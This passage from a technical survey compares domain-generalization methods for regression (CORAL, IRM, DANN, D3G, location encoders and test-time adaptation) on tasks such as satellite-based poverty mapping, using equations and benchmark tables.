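CORAL and IRM (invariant risk minimization) try to make the model ignore the domain by adding a penalty to the training loss. Write the prediction as $f(x) = w \cdot z + b$, where $z$ contains the features in the network's last hidden layer. Let $L_d$ be the MSE in training domain $d$, and let $\mu_d$ and $C_d$ be the mean and covariance matrix of its features. With $D$ domains, CORAL minimizes

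$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_d L_d + \frac{2\lambda}{D(D-1)}\sum_{d<e}\Big(\|\mu_d-\mu_e\|^2 + \|C_d-C_e\|^2\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and each squared norm is a sum of squared entries.

IRM looks for features for which a single linear predictor is the best possible one in every domain. In practice, developers use a simpler condition: multiplying all predictions in a domain by a constant should not lower that domain's error. The penalty is the squared slope of the domain's MSE when the constant is 1, so the full objective is

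$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_d \Big[L_d + \lambda\big(2\,\mathbb{E}_d[f(x)(f(x)-y)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose wealth equals $r + \eta m$, where $r$ is road density and $m$ is the share of metal roofs. The two are independent and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. In country A, $\eta$ is 1, and in country B it is −1. If the model predicts $r + cm$, its MSE is $(c-\eta)^2$, and the expectation in the IRM penalty is $c(c-\eta)$. Only $c = 0$ makes that expectation zero in both countries.

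If nine in ten training villages come from A, ERM chooses $c = 0.8$, with an MSE of 0.04 in A and 3.24 in B. IRM with a strong penalty has an MSE of 1 in both countries, so its worst-country error is much lower. But a model given the country as an input could predict without error in both. Roofs are informative in each country, but IRM discards them because their relationship to the label differs between the two.

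CORAL can discard useful information even if the relation between inputs and wealth is the same everywhere. The prediction is a linear function of the features, so a country's mean prediction is $w \cdot \mu_d + b$, where $\mu_d$ is the mean of its features. If the penalty makes all the feature means equal, every country gets the same mean prediction. Average wealth in the PovertyMap countries ranges from −0.4 to 0.8, so such a model's mean prediction would be wrong by 0.6 or more for at least one country.

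Neither penalty helped in the first tests on PovertyMap. In 2021, Koh and colleagues reported a worst-group correlation of 0.44 for CORAL and 0.43 for IRM, compared with 0.45 for ERM. The standard deviations over folds were 0.06 to 0.07, so these scores are practically the same. In Crasto and Rolf's later experiments, IRM scored 0.41 and CORAL scored 0.39.

DANN trains the features so that a second network cannot predict the domain from them. In Xu and colleagues' version of PovertyMap, its average MAE was 0.796 for combinations of country and wealth with more than 100 training images, about three times ERM's 0.256. Country and wealth are correlated in that training set, so removing information about the country from the features also tends to remove information about wealth. On CodeNet, DANN and ERM had almost the same error in the worst programming language. Xu and colleagues kept the pretrained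 language model's encoder fixed there, so DANN could change less of the network.

### Ten methods on large tables

*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023), the largest comparison of such methods for regression, tests ERM and nine alternatives on three tabular datasets. Two are for predicting the power consumption of cargo ships, one with synthetic and one with real measurements, and each has about 550,000 examples and 10 inputs. The third is for predicting air temperature and has 4.4 million examples and 123 weather inputs. The shifted test data come from a later period than the training data and from different wind speeds (for ships) or climates (for temperature).

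Each method had 20 random settings with three runs each, and Kolesnikov chose among the settings by average error on shifted validation data. The table gives the test MAE.

| Method | Ships, synthetic (kW) | Ships, real (kW) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, unshifted test data | 875 | 996 | 1.353 |
| ERM | 932 | 1,576 | 1.741 |
| CORAL | 916 | 1,679 | 1.741 |
| MMD | 917 | 1,579 | 1.737 |
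| DANN | 1,029 | 1,714 | 1.770 |
| IRM | 934 | 1,782 | 1.737 |
| IB-IRM | 1,136 | 1,531 | 1.759 |
| IB-ERM | 1,105 | 1,653 | 1.742 |
| V-REx | 1,094 | 1,628 | 1.739 |
| EQRM | 950 | 1,627 | 1.761 |
| Group DRO | 934 | 1,784 | 1.734 |

(MMD is another way of matching feature distributions. IB-IRM and IB-ERM also limit how much information the features carry, and EQRM minimizes a high quantile of the domain losses.)

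The shift raised ERM's error by 7%, 58% and 29% on the three datasets. The best alternative on each dataset lowered that error by only 1.7%, 2.9% and 0.4%, and none of these gains exceeds the standard deviation of ERM's score. IB-IRM was the best method on the real ship data and the worst on the synthetic data, so an evaluator could not have reliably picked the best method from either dataset alone.

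The choice of validation data mattered far more than the choice of method. When Kolesnikov selected settings by their error on unshifted validation data, ERM's error on the real ship data fell to 619 kW without the shift but rose to 2,253 kW with it, 43% higher than in the table. He calls the differences between the two selection rules minor, which fits the ranking of methods better than this result. More elaborate networks also did worse under the shift, with ERM errors of 1,883 to 2,215 kW on the ship data, compared with 1,576 kW for a plain network.

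These results are averages over all the shifted test data. A method could have improved predictions for the worst climate without changing the average much, so they are only indirect evidence about worst-group performance.

### A prediction head for each domain

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, keep the differences between domains. (The first author also led the work on C-Mixup.) Their method, D3G, trains one shared network with a separate final part, or head, for each training domain. For an example from a new domain $t$, it averages the predictions $f^{(d)}(x)$ of all the heads, weighted by the similarity $a_{dt}$ between domain $d$ and the new one:

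$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_d a_{dt}\, f^{(d)}(x)}{\sum_d a_{dt}}.$$

In the roof example, the two heads would learn $r + m$ and $r - m$. Suppose a new country has $\eta = 0.8$. If D3G gives the head for A a weight of 0.9 and the head for B a weight of 0.1, it predicts $r + 0.8m$, which is correct. The invariant model, which ignores roofs, has an MSE of 0.64. But if the similarities are wrong and the weights are reversed, D3G has an MSE of 2.56, four times that of the invariant model.

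The similarities combine a fixed part, such as geographic proximity, with a part that a small network learns from descriptions of the domains. For each training example, D3G also predicts the target using only the heads of the other domains, weighted by similarity, and adds the error to the training loss. This imitates test conditions, where the example's own domain has no head, and helps heads that have little data of their own.

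The theory behind D3G assumes that domains with similar descriptions have similar prediction functions. Apart from constants, the bound on the extra error in a new domain is then

$$B + \sqrt{\frac{C}{n N B^{r}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training domains, $n$ the number of examples in the smallest one, $C$ the complexity of the heads, and $r$ the number of dimensions in a domain's description. $B$ is how far from the new domain the method looks for similar ones. A larger $B$ brings in less similar domains, while a smaller one leaves fewer heads to average. If the description is a pair of coordinates, the best choice of $B$ makes the bound shrink with the fourth root of $nN$. Halving it therefore takes 16 times as many domains, which is a lot to ask of data from 23 African countries.

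D3G did well on a weather task in which each US state is a domain and the model predicts the next six months' temperatures from the previous six.

| Method | MSE, northern to southern states | MSE, eastern to western states |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.445 | 0.328 |
| IRM | 0.429 | 0.262 |
| CORAL | 0.401 | 0.283 |
| DANN | 0.394 | 0.515 |
| D3G | 0.342 | 0.236 |

Every method received the states' locations as inputs, so D3G's lower error does not come from extra information. However, its lead over IRM in the western states is well within its standard deviation of 0.063, and Yao, Yang and colleagues report only average errors for this task. Three other methods that adapt to individual domains did much worse than ERM in both tests, so adapting to domains is not enough without a good measure of how similar the domains are. Learning these similarities is also hard. In a land-use classification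 task in Asia, worst-group accuracy was 26.9% when all heads had equal weight, 21.2% with learned similarities alone, and 28.1% with learned and fixed similarities together.

D3G had a worst-group correlation of only 0.37 on PovertyMap in Crasto and Rolf's experiments, but these used two domains, urban and rural. With two domains, only one other head is available for the second loss, so the similarity cancels out of the formula. Each head trains on its own domain at full weight and on the other at half weight, because Crasto and Rolf gave the second loss a weight of one half. The result therefore shows little about how D3G would do with a head for each country and similarities based on distance.

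### Location instead of domain labels

A label such as "rural" treats a fishing village in one country and a desert settlement in another as the same kind of place. Crasto and Rolf use coordinates to make finer distinctions. Their model has four parts:

1. An image network turns the satellite image into features $g$.
2. A location encoder turns latitude and longitude into a list $\ell$ of 256 numbers.
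3. A fusion step combines $g$ and $\ell$ and predicts wealth.
4. During training only, a linear layer predicts from $\ell$ whether the place is urban or rural. The loss of this domain prediction is multiplied by 0.2 and added to the wealth loss.

The two main fusion methods differ in what location is allowed to change. The simpler one concatenates the features and applies a linear layer, while feature-wise modulation rescales and shifts each image feature by amounts that depend on location:

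$$w \cdot g + v \cdot \ell + b \qquad \text{or} \qquad w \cdot \big(\gamma(\ell) \odot g + \beta(\ell)\big) + b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. With concatenation, location can raise or lower the predicted wealth of a whole area, but a metal roof adds the same amount everywhere. With modulation, $\gamma(\ell)$ can be positive in one region and negative in another, so the same roof can count for or against wealth, as the roof example requires.

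They also compared several ways of encoding location. The simplest begins with four numbers, the sines and cosines of latitude and longitude. Random Fourier features are 512 waves of different frequencies across the map. GeoCLIP also starts from such waves, but its developers pretrained it to match Flickr photographs with their locations. SatCLIP is another pretrained encoder. The table gives worst-group correlations on PovertyMap, where ERM scores 0.45.

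| Location information | Concatenated | Concatenated, with domain prediction | Modulation | Modulation, with domain prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban or rural label only | – | 0.40 | – | 0.43 |
| Sines and cosines | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Random Fourier features | 0.53 | 0.54 | – | 0.56 |
| SatCLIP | 0.48 | 0.50 | – | 0.55 |
| GeoCLIP | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The best model, GeoCLIP with modulation, also has the highest overall correlation, 0.82. Adding concatenated GeoCLIP features to ERM gains 0.08, domain prediction another 0.01, and modulation another 0.03. The best model scores 0.57 with or without domain prediction, so the 0.01 gain depends on the order in which the components are added.

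Pretraining also contributes little. Random Fourier features match GeoCLIP when concatenated and are 0.01 behind with modulation, a difference too small to detect with standard errors of about 0.03. SatCLIP, which is also pretrained, does slightly worse than both. Most of the gain seems to come from representing location finely enough and letting it change how the model processes the image. Sines and cosines alone are a coarse representation, since moving 10 km changes each of them by less than 0.002. Domain prediction also helps most with this representation.

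Crasto and Rolf conclude that the worst group benefits when the location features reflect where the domains lie. This fits their species-recognition task, where domain prediction raised accuracy in the worst biome for all but one combination of encoder and fusion method, but it doesn't explain the best PovertyMap result. The choice of fusion method also doesn't transfer between tasks. On the species data, GeoCLIP with modulation reached 49.8% in the worst biome, below ERM's 53.1%, while concatenation reached 71.1%.

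### Coordinates in a country without labels

Coordinates help in the PovertyMap test countries even though the training data has no wealth labels from them. Climate, crops and building materials are often similar on both sides of a border, so a model trained on villages on one side can use location to estimate the general level of wealth on the other, or to judge how much wealth a type of roof indicates there.

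The benchmark's score may overstate this benefit for an agency that ranks villages within a single country, because location can help the model distinguish richer test countries from poorer ones without improving its ranking of villages within any of them.

Coordinates also make overfitting easier. A flexible location encoder can memorize the wealth around each training village, much as the forest models described earlier predicted biomass from location alone. This lowers the training loss without improving the image network. Far from any training village, the features in a Fourier encoding keep oscillating, but the model has no labels there from which to learn how they relate to wealth. Crasto and Rolf mention studies in which location encoders overfitted. They kept GeoCLIP's own weights fixed because earlier work had found that training them further could worsen predictions in new places.

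An evaluator can check for this by grouping the test villages by distance to the nearest training village and comparing the model with ERM at each distance. If the model's advantage disappears beyond, say, 300 km, an agency should use the image-only model for countries farther away than that.

### Larger pretrained models

In classification, a larger pretrained image model has helped the worst group more than any of these domain methods. For the land-use task in WILDS, Crasto and Rolf used CLIP, a network with 428 million parameters pretrained on images and captions. With ordinary training, its accuracy in the worst region was 47.6%, compared with 32.3% for the smaller network that Koh and colleagues used in 2021. Adding location and domain information raised CLIP's worst-region accuracy to 55.8%.

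The PovertyMap results have no such comparison, because Crasto and Rolf trained the 11-million-parameter image network from random initial weights. CLIP cannot directly replace this network, because CLIP takes ordinary color photographs and the PovertyMap images have additional spectral bands. A network pretrained on multispectral images might raise the worst-group correlation with or without coordinates, and running ERM with it would be the natural first test.

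Pretraining does not guarantee good predictions for rare cases in regression. On CodeNet, Xu and colleagues used a language model pretrained to predict numbers from program code. With ordinary training, its overall MAE was 269 ms. This is worse than always predicting 500 ms, the middle of the evenly spread test run times, which would give an MAE of about 250 ms. The model probably learned the typical run times in the training set too well. Similarly, pretraining on molecules improved predictions for ordinary property values but not for rare ones.

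### Adapting to unlabeled test data

An agency usually has satellite images of a country before it has any survey there. Test-time adaptation uses such unlabeled inputs to adjust a trained model. A common approach for classifiers is to concentrate the predicted probability on fewer classes, but a regression model usually outputs a single number instead of class probabilities.

Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, match the features instead. Matching every feature separately turned out to be unstable. In a network trained to read house numbers, only 353 of 2,048 features varied at all, and the variation covered just 14 independent directions. A loss that divides by each feature's variance then breaks down. Their method, SSA, avoids this in three steps:

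1. After training, find the directions in which the training features vary most, and store up to 100 of them with the variance $s_k^2$ along each.
2. For a batch of unlabeled test inputs, compute the mean $m_k$ (relative to the training mean) and variance $v_k$ of the features along each direction.
3. Adjust the scale and shift parameters in the network's normalization layers to reduce

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \alpha_k\left(\frac{m_k^2+s_k^2}{v_k} + \frac{m_k^2+v_k}{s_k^2} - 2\right).$$

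Each term is zero when the test batch has the same mean and variance as the training data. The weight $\alpha_k$ is larger for directions that affect the prediction more.

| Training data and test data | $R^2$ without adaptation | $R^2$ with SSA | $R^2$ after training on test-domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, then handwritten digits | 0.406 | 0.511 | 0.874 |
| Inland, then coastal house prices in California | 0.605 | 0.639 | 0.729 |
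| Head angles of one gender, then the other | 0.706 | 0.778 | 0.915 |

SSA closed between a fifth and a third of the gap to a model trained with labels. Several methods made for classification did worse than no adaptation. DANN, which uses the unlabeled test inputs during training, lowered the average $R^2$ for head angles from 0.706 to 0.520.

Adachi and colleagues do not report a worst-group score, but an evaluator can compute one from their results on age prediction with 13 kinds of image damage, such as blur and noise. Without adaptation, the lowest $R^2$ was −3.91, for reduced contrast. With SSA, the lowest was 0.44, for fog. A simpler method, which updates only the means and variances in the normalization layers, achieved most of this improvement, raising the lowest score to 0.39. For head angles, the lowest of the six scores rose only from 0.48 to 0.51.

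This method suits image damage, which changes the photograph but not the ages. A new country, however, may differ in wealth, and matching the feature means then causes the same problem as in CORAL. It pulls the country's average prediction toward the training average, which makes a poor country look richer than it is. A batch of only rural villages would have the same problem even in a familiar country. PovertyMap's official score could miss this error because correlation ignores constant offsets. An evaluator should therefore compare each group's mean signed error before and after adaptation, which requires a small labeled sample from the new country.
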